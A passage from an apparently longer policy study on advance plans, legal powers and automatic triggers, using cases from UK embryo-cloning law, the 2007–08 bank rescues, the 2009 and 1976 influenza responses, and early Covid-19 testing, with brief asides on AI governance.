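Courts have read some other statutes more narrowly. In 2023 News Corp argued that the digital editions of its newspapers should be free of value added tax, as printed newspapers were. It had lost at one tribunal, won at a higher one, and lost at the Court of Appeal. Hamblen and Burrows (2023), in *News Corp UK & Ireland Ltd v Commissioners for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs*, gave the Supreme Court's main judgment against the company. They applied Lord Wilberforce's test, but such tax exemptions must be read strictly. Even a regulator with a good case can't be sure that judges will read its statute to cover a new technology.

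*Applying Laws Across Time*, an article on how courts apply old statutes, objects that judges who go beyond a statute's words take on part of the legislature's job. Their rulings also nearly always apply retroactively, which raises a question of fairness, because people who relied on the words can later discover that they broke the law. A British laboratory that cloned an embryo for research in December 2001, relying on the High Court's ruling, would have discovered this by the end of January. According to Pattinson and Kind, most academic commentators on the case think that the Act did not cover Dolly's technique.

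### Writing a definition that lasts

Better drafting could have avoided the litigation. Spain's Law 35 of 1988, passed before Dolly and described in the 2004 survey *Variations and voids*, made it an offence to create human beings by cloning or by "any other procedure capable of originating several identical human beings". The law defined the offence by its result, so its drafters did not need to predict the technique. The European Union faced a related difficulty when it had to add general-purpose models late to an AI law built around particular uses.

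Britain replaced its definition of an embryo in 2008, seven years after the High Court ruling. An embryo is now defined as "a live human embryo", and the Act also covers an egg undergoing any process that can result in one. Ministers can now widen the definition by regulation as science develops, without a new Act.

Scientists have since found a way around the new wording too. They can grow stem cells, often made from skin cells, into structures that closely resemble embryos, without using an egg or sperm. Jackson (2024), in *Regulating embryo models in the UK*, reports that the Authority assumes these models are not embryos in law, so researchers need no licence and face no 14-day limit. Ministers could bring the models under the Act by regulation, but had not done so. Everyone working on the models would then have to get a full embryo-research licence before continuing, because the Act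 has no lighter set of rules for them. Scientists and others were drawing up a voluntary code instead.

### Did the regulator make the difference?

The United States had no equivalent of the Authority. President Bill Clinton called human cloning morally unacceptable, barred federal money for it in March 1997 and asked privately funded scientists to hold off. Congress debated bans but passed none. The company that announced cloned embryos in November 2001 was privately funded, so the funding restriction did not stop it.

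Nobody is known to have produced a cloned child in either country, so it is hard to credit the British regulator with preventing one. The simpler explanation is that nobody knew how to clone a child. Lord Winston, a fertility specialist, told the Lords in 2001 that any attempt by Antinori or anyone else would almost certainly fail. He said that most human embryos already have severe chromosome faults, and that cloned animals were often abnormal, probably because some genes work properly only if they come from a particular parent. He also doubted the American company's announcement. The Korean scientist Woo Suk Hwang later claimed to have cloned a human embryo and taken stem cells from it, but his claim turned out to be fraudulent.

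The Authority still had some power over a would-be cloner during the 19 days. Baroness Walmsley pointed out that Antinori would have needed British doctors and donated eggs, and that storing eggs without a licence was a crime. The Authority had a clearer effect on research. After the appeal, British scientists could clone embryos only under licence, while privately funded American scientists faced no comparable federal control.

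But these obstacles would not have stopped an established clinic with its own doctors and patients and a licence to store eggs. Fertility clinics usually transfer an embryo within a week of making it, so if cloning had been as routine as fertility treatment in 2001, such a clinic could have started a pregnancy before the emergency Act came into force. Ministers could easily have removed that risk. They had promised the ban by January 2001, and when they finally wrote it, the offence was one sentence long.

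## Bank rescue plans in the 2007–08 financial crisis

In 2004, British officials rehearsed the failure of a large bank and realised they had no good way to handle one. They still had none in September 2007, when depositors queued to withdraw their money from Northern Rock. The US Treasury had a written list of rescue options before the worst of the crisis a year later, but it could not use any of them until Congress passed a law. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, already had the power to make emergency loans, but economists still disagree about whether it could have used that power to save the investment bank Lehman Brothers.

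### The run on Northern Rock

Northern Rock was Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender, with assets of more than £100 billion. It funded its mortgages partly with savers' deposits, but it relied heavily on short-term loans from other banks and on selling mortgages to investors. In August 2007 bad debts in the American mortgage market made banks wary of lending to each other. Northern Rock struggled to replace its loans as they came due, so it asked the Bank of England for help.

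The BBC reported the request at 8:30 pm on 13 September, before the terms were final. Queues formed outside branches the next day. The *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report*, published by a committee of MPs in January 2008, calls this the first run on a British bank since Victorian times. Customers withdrew about a fifth of their deposits in three days. The queues ended after the Treasury promised on 17 September to guarantee deposits.

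The Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority, which supervised banks, shared responsibility for handling a banking crisis. The National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009) describes their preparations. Their 2004 exercise showed that nobody had worked out how to deal with an insolvent bank whose failure could damage other banks, or who would be in charge. The Treasury did not consider resolving these questions a priority while the economy was doing well. In 2005 the three bodies concluded that the law effectively left them two choices, to let a bank fail or to bail it out, and that these would not be enough in a crisis. After two more exercises they decided to develop a special procedure for failing banks, and in May 2007, four months before the run on Northern Rock, they agreed to write a consultation document.

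The officials had about three years of lead time, counted from the first exercise, but their response time was more than four years because the permanent law did not receive royal assent until February 2009. Most of the delay came before the run, when they knew about the gap but had no deadline for closing it.

### Five months without the power to take over

In September 2007 the UK government had no law that would let it nationalise Northern Rock, and no draft of one. If the bank had gone into ordinary insolvency, its depositors would have waited months for their money alongside its other creditors. The Treasury asked a team of officials to start drafting while Northern Rock looked for a buyer. No acceptable buyer came forward, so the government announced on 17 February 2008 that it would nationalise the bank, and did so five days later under the new Banking (Special Provisions) Act.

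During those five months, the Treasury guaranteed much of the debt of a company it did not control. Northern Rock kept lending customers up to 125 per cent of the value of their homes. It made more than £1.8 billion of these loans between September and February, although it had promised about £1 billion of them before the run. The National Audit Office thought the Treasury could have asked for stricter conditions in return for its support, so the missing law does not fully explain the lending.

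The Treasury was also short of people. Its financial stability team had 17 officials before the crisis, and the leadership of its Northern Rock work changed twice in about six months. The Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for taking days to finalise a rescue loan that they should have announced within hours, and for failing to plan the announcement of the guarantee that stopped the run. The authorities could have prepared for both the loan and the announcement without a new law.

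The new power helped the authorities act quickly when another mortgage bank, Bradford & Bingley, failed. On 27 September 2008 the Financial Services Authority decided that the bank could no longer take deposits. Two days later Abbey National bought its deposits and branches, and the government took over the rest. The National Audit Office called having suitable powers "crucial" to this speed. The authorities had also been watching Bradford & Bingley for some time and had learned from Northern Rock, which may also have helped, but without the Act they could not have forced the transfer.

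The Banking Act 2009 made such powers permanent. The Bank of England can now sell a failing bank to a private buyer or move its business to a publicly controlled "bridge bank", and the Treasury can take a bank into temporary public ownership. Accountancy Age's *King urges 'billions' for depositor fund* (2008) quotes Mervyn King, the Bank's governor, as saying that with such a regime Northern Rock "would have been dealt with immediately". King complained that the Bank would only be able to recommend that the Financial Services Authority start the process. The Treasury Committee had wanted to keep the new powers away from the Authority, which it blamed for supervising Northern Rock badly. A supervisor that has missed a bank's problems may be slow to declare that the bank has failed.

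King's claim was probably too strong. Northern Rock closed accounts by hand, and it estimated that repaying all its depositors would take 10 to 12 weeks, with mistakes in a quarter of cases. A special regime could have worked quickly only if another bank had been willing to take over the deposits at once. In a later report, the Treasury Committee similarly warned that new legislation "must not be seen as a panacea" (quoted on the legal blog Corporate Law and Governance, 2008).

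### The "Break the Glass" plan

Henry Paulson, who became US Treasury secretary in July 2006, told his staff that summer to prepare for a financial shock. They considered terrorist attacks, power blackouts, hedge fund losses and the failure of a major financial firm. By early 2007 they knew many borrowers with poor credit would lose their homes, but Paulson later admitted he had not realized how far the trouble in mortgage investments could spread.

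In March 2008 the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed over a weekend. Two Treasury officials, Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel, then wrote a memo on what to do if the crisis got worse, which went through more than a dozen versions. They called the plan "Break the Glass," after fire alarms kept behind a pane of glass. Bank Director's *Break the Glass* describes how they and Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson took it to Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, in April.

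The memo was about banks that had too little capital, which is the amount by which a bank's assets exceed its debts. A bank with $100 of assets and $92 of debts has $8 of capital, and it becomes insolvent if its assets lose more than 8 per cent of their value. Swagel (2009), in *The Financial Crisis*, lists four options:

- buy the banks' bad mortgage investments
- insure those investments against losses
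- buy shares in the banks, which would give them new capital directly
- refinance risky mortgages into loans with a government guarantee, so that fewer borrowers defaulted

Kashkari and Swagel envisioned a $500 billion fund when one estimate put American financial firms' losses on mortgage investments at $250 billion.

All four options needed an act of Congress, and the Treasury saw no chance of getting one. The economy was still growing in April. Swagel thought Congress would agree only if Paulson and Bernanke announced that the financial system was about to collapse, by which time it might be too late. In *Bank Capital, Phase 1*, three other Treasury officials, Jester, Nason and Norton (2018), also recall a fear that asking Congress for emergency powers and being refused might itself set off the collapse.

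These are the recollections of officials with reputations to defend, as Swagel acknowledges. Congress was sometimes more willing to act. In July 2008 Paulson asked for powers to support Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two huge mortgage companies, and Congress granted them within weeks. But investors were already selling the companies' shares by then, so the request revealed little new to them. A request in April for a general bank rescue fund would have alarmed investors much more.

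Officials can ask for emergency powers before a crisis. When the British authorities agreed in May 2007 to consult on a regime for failing banks, they had no particular bank in mind and no reason to expect a panic. Asking is safest when few people think the powers will be needed, but that is also when it is hardest to get a legislature's attention.

### What Congress passed and what the Treasury did

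Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. On 18 September Paulson and Bernanke asked congressional leaders for $700 billion to buy mortgage investments, which was the first option in the memo. The Treasury and the leaders of both parties agreed on a bill by 27 September, but two days later the House of Representatives rejected it by 228 votes to 205. American shares lost more than $1 trillion in value that day. The House passed a revised bill on 3 October, 15 days after the first request.

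A finished draft in April would have saved some of those 15 days, but it would not have prevented the defeat in the House, because the members who voted no already had a complete bill. The memo was more useful for what came next. On 14 October the Treasury announced that it would buy $250 billion of shares in banks, the third option. It had dropped the plan to buy mortgage investments, at least temporarily.

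Jester and colleagues explain the problems with buying the banks' mortgage-backed securities. The banks held more than 20,000 different ones, and the Treasury could not expect to run even test auctions before December. A purchase would also add to a bank's capital only if the government paid more than the value in the bank's accounts. If a bank values a security at $60 and sells it for $60, it has more cash but no more capital. By contrast, $1 of new capital could support $8 to $12 of lending.

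The Treasury could change course because the Act defined "troubled assets" broadly. The term covered mortgage investments and any other financial instrument whose purchase the secretary, after consulting the Fed's chairman, judged necessary for financial stability. The Treasury later used the same clause to invest in car manufacturers. The clause covered methods that its drafters had not specified, as did the 2001 ban on implanting any human embryo created without fertilisation.

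The broad wording also did political damage. Swagel says that Congress would never have approved a plan to buy shares in banks, and that the switch to buying them was a genuine response to worsening markets. Jester and colleagues add that, before the final vote, they and Bernanke advised Paulson that the government would probably have to buy shares, and that Paulson agreed and told President George W. Bush. Markets were falling that week, so the accounts are compatible. But members of Congress who thought they were voting to buy mortgage investments had some reason to feel misled, and Swagel reports growing hostility to the rescue in Congress and beyond.

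Even the new Act did not let the Treasury force a bank to accept its money, so the Treasury offered generous terms to both healthy and weak banks, with a dividend of 5 per cent for the first five years and 9 per cent after that.

### The Fed's standing power and Lehman Brothers

The Fed normally lends only to banks that take deposits. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which dates from the 1930s, allowed it to lend to other firms in "unusual and exigent circumstances" if the loan was "secured to the satisfaction of the Reserve Bank." The Fed had seldom used the power before 2008, according to *The Legal Criteria for Fed Assistance* (Ball, 2018).

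The power let the Fed act within days. In March 2008 it lent against $29 billion of doubtful assets to help the bank J.P. Morgan buy Bear Stearns, and took on most of the risk that the assets would lose value. It also opened the Primary Dealer Credit Facility, which lent to securities firms. In September it rescued the insurer AIG with a loan, and the government received rights to about 80 per cent of the company's shares.

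It did not rescue Lehman Brothers. Bernanke later said that Lehman had too little collateral (assets pledged as security for a loan) and that the Fed could have saved it only by "breaking the law". Ball (2016), in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, disputes this. Laurence Ball, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, starts from the firm's balance sheet. At realistic values, Lehman had about $570 billion of assets and about the same amount of liabilities. Of those liabilities, $115 billion was unsecured debt that would not fall due for at least a year. Suppose all the other creditors had demanded their money at once and Lehman had been unable to sell anything. It would have needed to borrow

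$570 billion − $115 billion = $455 billion

and it could have pledged all $570 billion of its assets, or 25 per cent more than the loan. The margin is the same size as the long-term debt, because those lenders could not demand early repayment.

That was the worst case. Ball estimated that Lehman needed about $88 billion to keep going for weeks or months and had at least $131 billion of assets that the Fed's facility for securities firms would have accepted. *Lehman's Collateral and the Feasibility of Liquidity Support* (Ball, 2018) gives later figures of $84 billion and at least $114 billion.

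Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy*, a reply by two of Ball's colleagues, doubts that Lehman was solvent, that the Fed could lend to an insolvent firm, and that a rescue would have limited the crisis. The first doubt is reasonable, since Ball himself estimates the firm's capital at between minus $2 billion and plus $13 billion. The worst-case margin would also disappear if the assets lost another fifth of their value. On the second point, Ball replies that section 13(3), as it stood in 2008, did not require a borrower to be solvent.

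Ball has stronger evidence on why the Fed refused. Fed staff had studied ways to help Lehman since March, but the surviving records from before the bankruptcy contain little about Lehman's collateral and nothing about the legal limits of section 13(3). Eight days after the bankruptcy, Bernanke told Congress that the Fed and the Treasury had "declined to commit public funds" because investors had had time to prepare. He first gave the legal explanation on 7 October, and later said he regretted not having been more straightforward in September. Ball concludes that Paulson made the decision, although the law left it to the Fed, and that political opposition to bailouts probably influenced him. The law does not seem to have stopped the Fed from attempting a rescue, whether or not one would have worked.

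The five cases had different combinations of plans and powers.

| Case | Plan beforehand | Legal power beforehand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Rock, September 2007 | None for a takeover | None for a takeover | Nationalisation after five months |
| Bear Stearns, March 2008 | None at the Treasury | Section 13(3) | Sale with Fed support over a weekend |
| Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | Options studied by Fed staff | Section 13(3), but its reach is disputed | Bankruptcy |
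| Bradford & Bingley, September 2008 | Yes | Emergency Act of February 2008 | Sale and nationalisation within two days |
| American banks, autumn 2008 | Memo with four options | None until 3 October | $250 billion programme, 26 days after the request to Congress |

Officials were able to rescue Bear Stearns quickly without a plan because they already had the legal authority, while the Treasury could not use its plan until it had the authority to carry it out. But Lehman's bankruptcy shows that officials with legal authority and a list of options can still decide not to act. None of the American officials had agreed beforehand on a condition that would commit them to a rescue. They had reason not to, since lenders who can count on a rescue have little incentive to be careful.

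### Narrowing the emergency power

The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 stopped the Fed from using section 13(3) to rescue a single firm. Under that section, the Fed can now lend only through programmes open to a broad range of solvent borrowers, and only with the Treasury secretary's approval. The Act also created a procedure for winding up large financial firms that are not ordinary banks. Swagel (2015), in *Legal, Political, and Institutional Constraints on the Financial Crisis Policy Response*, names the lack of authority to deal with such firms as one of the main legal constraints in 2008.

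Supporters of the narrowing can point to Bear Stearns. Unelected officials exposed the public to losses on $29 billion of doubtful assets without a vote, and by Swagel's account politicians took some time to realise this. Bear Stearns's bondholders lost nothing, which gave other firms' lenders reason to expect the same. The winding-up procedure gives officials an alternative to bailout and bankruptcy, much as the Banking Act did in Britain.

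The argument against Dodd–Frank's approach is that a central bank can lend in a weekend, while a legislature may hesitate or vote no, as the House did in September 2008. Winding up one firm may also frighten the creditors of others if several are in trouble at once. A Treasury secretary who opposes bailouts can now veto a programme that the Fed thinks necessary. That may be a smaller change than it appears, because the Fed had already deferred to Paulson, then Treasury secretary, over Lehman. Equitable Growth's *Lehman Brothers Once Again…* quotes a commentator who doubts that Dodd–Frank reduced the Fed's discretion much.

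The pandemic tested part of the new arrangement in 2020. R Street's *Meet the new boss* recounts how the Fed revived its 2008 lending programmes and invented new ones within weeks, though the full set had taken years to develop the first time. The Treasury pledged $50 billion to cover possible losses. The narrower power was therefore still enough for a panic across whole markets, and the Fed could use the old programmes as drafts. It also had a cooperative Treasury secretary and did not have to decide whether to save a firm like Lehman.

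### Scores for the largest banks

After the crisis, regulators also agreed on a way to identify the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide. They score each large bank on factors such as its size, its links with other financial firms and its business abroad. According to Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, a score above set thresholds automatically brings closer supervision and requirements for planning and extra capital.

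These triggers are agreed in advance and operate before any panic. But the score measures how much harm a bank's failure would cause, not how likely the bank is to fail. Northern Rock, a mostly domestic mortgage lender, would almost certainly have been below the global threshold. A bank just above a threshold also has an incentive to rearrange its business to lower its score.

Chatham House argues that the response to the crisis worked as well as it did because governments could use existing central banks, finance ministries and international forums. For AI, it recommends frameworks that governments negotiate in advance and can activate quickly, including draft emergency powers. It also cautions that advanced economies dominated the rule-making after 2008. Many poorer countries hurt by the crisis had little say in the new rules but had to live with them. Negotiating before a crisis leaves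 time to include such countries, but governments that keep the group small to agree quickly would exclude them again.

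## Automatic pandemic triggers in the 2009 influenza outbreak

Unlike American officials in the banking crisis, some governments had committed in advance to a response to pandemic influenza. Their contracts with vaccine makers took effect when the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic. WHO did so on 11 June 2009, and the first vaccine was ready that September. But the declaration depended on how widely a virus had spread, not how dangerous it was, and most people who caught this one were only mildly ill. Rich countries were left with tens of millions of doses they didn't need.

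### The six phases

WHO published its first pandemic plan in 1999, two years after the first known human cases of the bird flu virus H5N1. It issued a third version, which had six phases, on 25 April 2009, as news of the new outbreak was spreading.

| Phase | Condition | Main action in affected countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No animal influenza virus is known to have infected people | Write and rehearse plans |
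| 2 | An animal virus has infected people | Write and rehearse plans |
| 3 | Scattered human cases or small clusters | Write and rehearse plans |
| 4 | Spread between people that can sustain outbreaks in a community | Try to contain the outbreak |
| 5 | Sustained community outbreaks in two countries of one WHO region | Carry out the national pandemic plan |
| 6 | The same, plus a country in another region | Carry out the national pandemic plan |

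A committee led by Harvey Fineberg, an American public health scholar, later reviewed this system in WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011). The committee called the structure needlessly complex, with more phases than distinct responses.

None of the phases depends on how many patients die. Under the 1999 plan, WHO would have declared a pandemic only if serious illness and death were likely in at least one part of the population. The 2005 plan still listed severity among the factors WHO might consider, and the 2009 plan made it a separate assessment. The planners had H5N1 in mind, which kills about 60 per cent of people with confirmed infections. If it had begun to spread easily, nobody would have needed a separate measure of severity.

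### From Mexico to phase 6

In March and April 2009 Mexican health authorities noticed unusual outbreaks of respiratory illness. On 23 April laboratories in Canada and the United States confirmed that patients in Mexico and two children in California had the same new virus, an H1N1 strain that soon became known as swine flu. WHO declared an international emergency on 25 April, then raised its pandemic alert level to phase 4 on 27 April and phase 5 on 29 April.

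Phase 4 was supposed to trigger an attempt to stop the outbreak at its source with antiviral drugs and quarantine. But the advisers who recommended phase 4 said at the same meeting that the virus had already spread too far to contain. WHO had stockpiled three million courses of the antiviral drug oseltamivir for containment. On 2 May it decided to send them to Mexico and 71 poorer countries instead, and the last shipment arrived on 25 May. Although the containment plan was useless, WHO could still use the drugs for another purpose because they were ready to ship and it had rehearsed sending them out.

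By 9 June, less than seven weeks after the laboratories' finding, 73 countries had reported 26,563 confirmed cases. Margaret Chan, WHO's director-general, declared phase 6 two days later. In the same statement, she said the pandemic would probably be of "moderate severity", at least in its early days, but the phase system had no way to declare a moderate pandemic.

Even that judgement was uncertain. Among 899 hospital patients in Mexico that spring, 58 became critically ill, and 41 per cent of those died. In August a council of scientists advising the American president described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 deaths in the United States, which was about five times too high. The WHO review concluded that severity remained very uncertain well after governments needed to order vaccine.

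### The vaccine orders

*The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), an independent review for the UK's four governments, reports that Britain's advance agreements let it buy between 30 million and 132 million doses. The upper figure was enough for two doses per person, and David Williams reported in the magazine *Public Finance* that the government ordered the full amount. The automatic trigger explains only part of this order, because ministers chose the quantity. On 15 May, nearly four weeks before phase 6, they had also announced agreements for up to 90 million doses.

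An advance contract could spare a government from negotiating during a pandemic, but it could not speed up the growth of the vaccine virus. WHO's partner laboratories released the first strain suitable for manufacture on 27 May. China began vaccinating on 21 September and Britain on 21 October, 19 weeks after phase 6. In September, influenza-like illness in the United States was already above the level expected from seasonal flu. Early vaccine supplies were small, partly because the vaccine strains grew poorly in the chicken eggs that most manufacturers use.

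The vaccine still came in time to do some good. Britain had recorded 137 deaths by 29 October and 457 by the following March, so about 70 per cent of the recorded deaths came after the first week of vaccination. Hine notes that no earlier pandemic vaccine had reached Britain while the virus was still making people ill.

Demand for the vaccine was far below what governments had ordered. Tests showed that most people needed only one dose instead of two, and public concern faded. The Independent's *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn* reported that England had given about 4.88 million doses to people in priority groups and still held just over 20 million. The government could cut its order from Baxter, which had accepted a break clause, but not its order from GlaxoSmithKline, which had refused one. In January 2010 the French health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, cancelled 50 million of the 94 million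 doses that France had ordered.

Hine still considered advance contracts valuable, but recommended that future ones let the buyer change the quantity. The Health Protection Agency, which had run much of the early response in England, told the review that nobody had developed triggers for stopping an action. Efforts to slow the early spread, for example, lasted longer than planned and kept skilled staff busy meeting flights from Mexico. The government had arranged in advance to buy vaccine but not for anyone to give it, so it had to negotiate with family doctors during the pandemic. Hine suggested a "sleeping contract" with them for next time.

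Poorer countries had no such contracts. Two manufacturers had pledged 110 million doses of H5N1 vaccine to WHO before the outbreak, but neither had signed a legal agreement. The companies agreed in May 2009 to give H1N1 vaccine instead, WHO began negotiating terms in late July, and the first company signed in November. Donated vaccine became available only in late February 2010, nine months after the last of the antiviral drugs arrived. By the end of May 2010, only 19 of the 44 eligible African countries had received any, mostly because the others had not finished the distribution plans that WHO required. Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination In WHO Avian Flu Response* (2010) noted that rich countries were disposing of surplus vaccine while poorer ones were still waiting.

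### The charge of industry influence

The surplus led critics to ask who had gained from the declaration. In June 2010 the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, published *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"*, an investigation by the journalists Cohen and Carter (2010). It reported that key scientists advising WHO on pandemic planning had done paid work for drug companies that stood to gain from their guidance, and that WHO had never disclosed this. The journal's editorial, *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu* (2010), cited an estimate by the bank JP Morgan that drug companies had made $7 billion to $10 billion from the vaccines.

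The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states concerned with human rights, held its own inquiry under the British MP Paul Flynn. Flynn (2010) argued in *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* that the authorities' decisions and advice had distorted public health priorities. The Council's parliamentary assembly (PACE) endorsed the inquiry's conclusions on 24 June. PACE (2010) claimed "overwhelming evidence" that WHO had vastly overrated the pandemic's seriousness, and said governments had wasted large sums of public money.

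Critics also suspected WHO of changing the definition of a pandemic to fit a mild virus. WHO's website had said that pandemics cause "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", and WHO removed that statement on 4 May 2009 without announcing the change.

Fineberg's committee read WHO's internal documents and interviewed its staff, its advisers and company representatives. It found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced, or tried to influence, WHO's decisions. If WHO had wanted to activate the contracts, it could have declared phase 6 sooner, but it waited until the virus was undeniably spreading through communities in several regions. WHO had also drafted the 2009 phases months before anyone knew of H1N1. It began work on them in November 2007 and put a draft on its website for public comment in October 2008.

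This evidence is fairly strong on the timing of phase 6 but weaker on whether ties to industry had affected advisers' views more generally, because internal documents might not reveal that. Five members of the emergency committee that advised Chan, and one adviser to it, had declared potential conflicts of interest, but WHO made suspicion worse by keeping the members' names secret until August 2010.

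Two Canadian doctors quoted in Inside Story blamed WHO's "rigid adherence to pre-existing pandemic plans" rather than a conspiracy. Their simpler explanation fits the record better, since the virus met the published conditions for phase 6 and WHO declared that phase.

### Measuring severity

The WHO review recommended a simpler system, perhaps with only three phases, and a more flexible response based on risk. It also recommended that WHO measure the severity of every influenza epidemic, including seasonal ones. In 2009 many countries did not know their normal rates of hospital admission and death from influenza, so they could not tell how unusual the new figures were. Admission rates could also mislead, as in Mexico, which at first put every patient in hospital to slow the spread and so made the illness look more severe than it was.

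In 2013 WHO replaced the six phases with four (interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition). The new phases describe the global situation, and each country chooses its own measures according to the risk it faces. A country with few cases no longer has to step up its response because of outbreaks on another continent. But each government must now assess its own risk, which takes time, and some have few staff trained to do it.

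A trigger based on severity would have been too slow for ordering vaccine in 2009. Manufacturers needed about 20 weeks after the virus was isolated to produce the first usable doses, so officials could not have waited for reliable death rates before starting production. But they could have used those rates later to decide how much vaccine to accept and whom to vaccinate.

### The 1976 swine flu programme

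The United States had learned in 1976 that combining these decisions could do harm. Early that year, soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a swine flu virus, and one of them died after leaving his sickbed for a forced march, as Fineberg recalled in an interview with WNYC Studios. Scientists thought the virus was the same type as the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed at least 20 million people. In March, David Sencer, the head of the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), asked for a decision within two weeks on whether to make a vaccine and give it to the whole population. President Gerald Ford approved the plan.

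*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study for the next administration's health secretary, records that more than 40 million Americans received the vaccine but the disease never reappeared. The government suspended the programme in December because of a link between the vaccine and Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often causes paralysis and can kill. Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk at about one death for every two million people vaccinated, or some 20 deaths in all.

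In the chapter *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that only manufacturing was urgent, because the companies had to buy eggs and prepare the virus, and that officials could have decided on mass vaccination later. Officials also failed to write down the plan's assumptions, such as one dose per person and three months to vaccinate everyone, or to say what evidence would make them change course. By summer there was still no sign of a pandemic, but Ford's advisers kept saying that one was possible and that its probability was unknown, so Ford had no clear grounds for reconsidering. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that Sencer could have made mass vaccination depend on an automatic trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

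Suppose a vaccine costs $200 million to make and $300 million to administer, and the chance of a pandemic is one in ten. A government that commits to both steps at once spends $500 million. If it makes the vaccine and waits for a second outbreak before using it, it spends on average

$200 million + (0.1 × $300 million) = $230 million

and saves $270 million. But if a pandemic does come, people will get the vaccine later. Since that happens one time in ten, waiting is worthwhile only if the delay would then do less than $2.7 billion of harm.

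In a severe pandemic the harm could easily be greater. Leading sceptics of the programme told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and carried out vaccination within two months of a second outbreak. The 2009 virus reached 73 countries in less time. Waiting to give the injections is much safer if the clinics, staff and syringes are ready in advance.

### What a false alarm costs

Neustadt and Fineberg thought the programme's most lasting damage was to the CDC's reputation. A television science reporter told them that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency that journalists considered above suspicion. They expected people to accuse the agency of crying "wolf" the next time it proposed a new kind of preventive medicine. This was only a prediction, and Americans were losing trust in many institutions anyway after Vietnam and Watergate. But the danger is real, because a vaccination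 campaign needs millions of people to believe the warning.

WHO worsened its own loss of trust in 2009. It stopped routine press conferences on the pandemic after declaring phase 6, just when people needed to hear that a pandemic could be mild. When journalists began to allege that it had acted to benefit drug companies, it took almost five months to respond.

The American network that monitored Soviet atomic tests had false alarms, but they cost little and the public did not hear of them. A pandemic declaration is public and can commit governments to spending hundreds of millions of pounds, so a few false alarms may be enough to make people ignore the next declaration. Raising the threshold for a declaration would reduce false alarms but delay the response to a real pandemic.

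A better remedy is to match each trigger to how easily officials can undo the action it sets off. Officials learn early how far a virus has spread, so spread is a good trigger for starting vaccine production under a contract with a break clause. They learn its severity later and can use that to decide on mass vaccination, which they can't reverse. Britain would still have had surplus vaccine in 2009 under this arrangement, but it could have cancelled more of the order. The same remedy applies to the capability thresholds that AI labs set for their models.

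## Tests, emergency law and vaccines in the Covid-19 pandemic

The virus that causes Covid-19 appeared in the Chinese city of Wuhan in late 2019, and Chinese scientists published its genome on 11 January 2020. It was a coronavirus, but Britain and many other countries had planned for influenza, as they had before the 2009 outbreak. Some preparations worked anyway. South Korea had an approved commercial test 24 days after the genome was published, and an American company began the first human trial of a vaccine 65 days after publication. Britain passed a very long emergency law in less than a week but abandoned its national pandemic strategy almost as soon as the virus arrived.

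### Tests in South Korea and the United States

In 2015 an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), which is caused by another coronavirus, infected 186 people in South Korea and killed 38. At first the government's central laboratory did all the testing. According to *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea*, the authorities added 17 regional laboratories on 30 May, 5 commercial ones on 3 June and 40 hospitals on 6 June, but there were still too few tests. After the outbreak South Korea passed a law that let its regulator authorise unlicensed tests in an emergency.

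South Korea and the United States both confirmed their first Covid case on 20 January 2020. A week later, Korean officials called about 20 biotechnology firms to a meeting. *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development* describes how the officials shared what they knew about the virus and promised fast approval for anyone who made a test. The regulator authorised the first kit on 4 February, and *Public Health Emergency and Crisis Management* reports that the country could do more than 15,000 tests a day before the end of the month.

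The United States has had an emergency approval law since 2004. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used it on 4 February, the same day as the Koreans, to authorise a test that the CDC had made for public health laboratories. But when state laboratories tried the kits, one of the three components often gave positive readings on samples that contained no virus. Most of the laboratories could not use the kits and had to send samples to the CDC in Atlanta.

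University and hospital laboratories could have helped. They can normally use their own tests without FDA authorisation, but the FDA required it once the government declared an emergency. On 26 February, officials let the state laboratories leave out the faulty component. On 29 February, the FDA allowed qualified laboratories to start using their own tests before it had reviewed them.

An emergency law meant to speed up approval had therefore held back the laboratories that could have replaced the faulty test. They started 25 days after the first Korean approval. If infections double every five days, they increase 32-fold in 25 days.

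The FDA had good reason to be careful, since a bad test leads infected people to believe they are healthy. South Korea's regulator took that risk by authorising kits without clinical validation, according to *Evaluation of Four Commercial Kits for SARS-CoV-2 Real-Time Reverse-Transcription Polymerase Chain Reaction*, and four were on the market by 15 March. To catch bad kits, officials had more than 100 laboratories check their accuracy. The American rules left the United States dependent on a single test, so one manufacturing fault stopped most testing there.

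Both countries had an emergency approval law, so the law alone can't explain the difference. South Korea also had firms ready to use it. *Searching for Digital Technologies in Containment and Mitigation Strategies* reports that three of the first five companies with authorised kits had received government research money since the MERS outbreak. But South Korea's preparation was far from complete. *COVID-19 in South Korea*, which dates the first approval to 7 February, says that many experts thought the country had done too little after 2015, and that it never built the specialised hospitals it had wanted.

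### From a flu exercise to the Coronavirus Act

In October 2016 more than 950 people from British government departments, hospitals, prisons and local services took part in Exercise Cygnus. For three days they rehearsed their response to the seventh week of an influenza pandemic affecting up to half the population. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020), which the government published four years later, concluded that Britain's plans and resources could not cope with a severe pandemic.

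The government set up a board in March 2017 to correct the weaknesses. One of its tasks was to draft a law giving ministers the powers they would need in a severe influenza pandemic. A version of this *Pandemic Influenza (Emergency) Bill* (2020) is dated 21 January 2020, ten days after the coronavirus genome was published.

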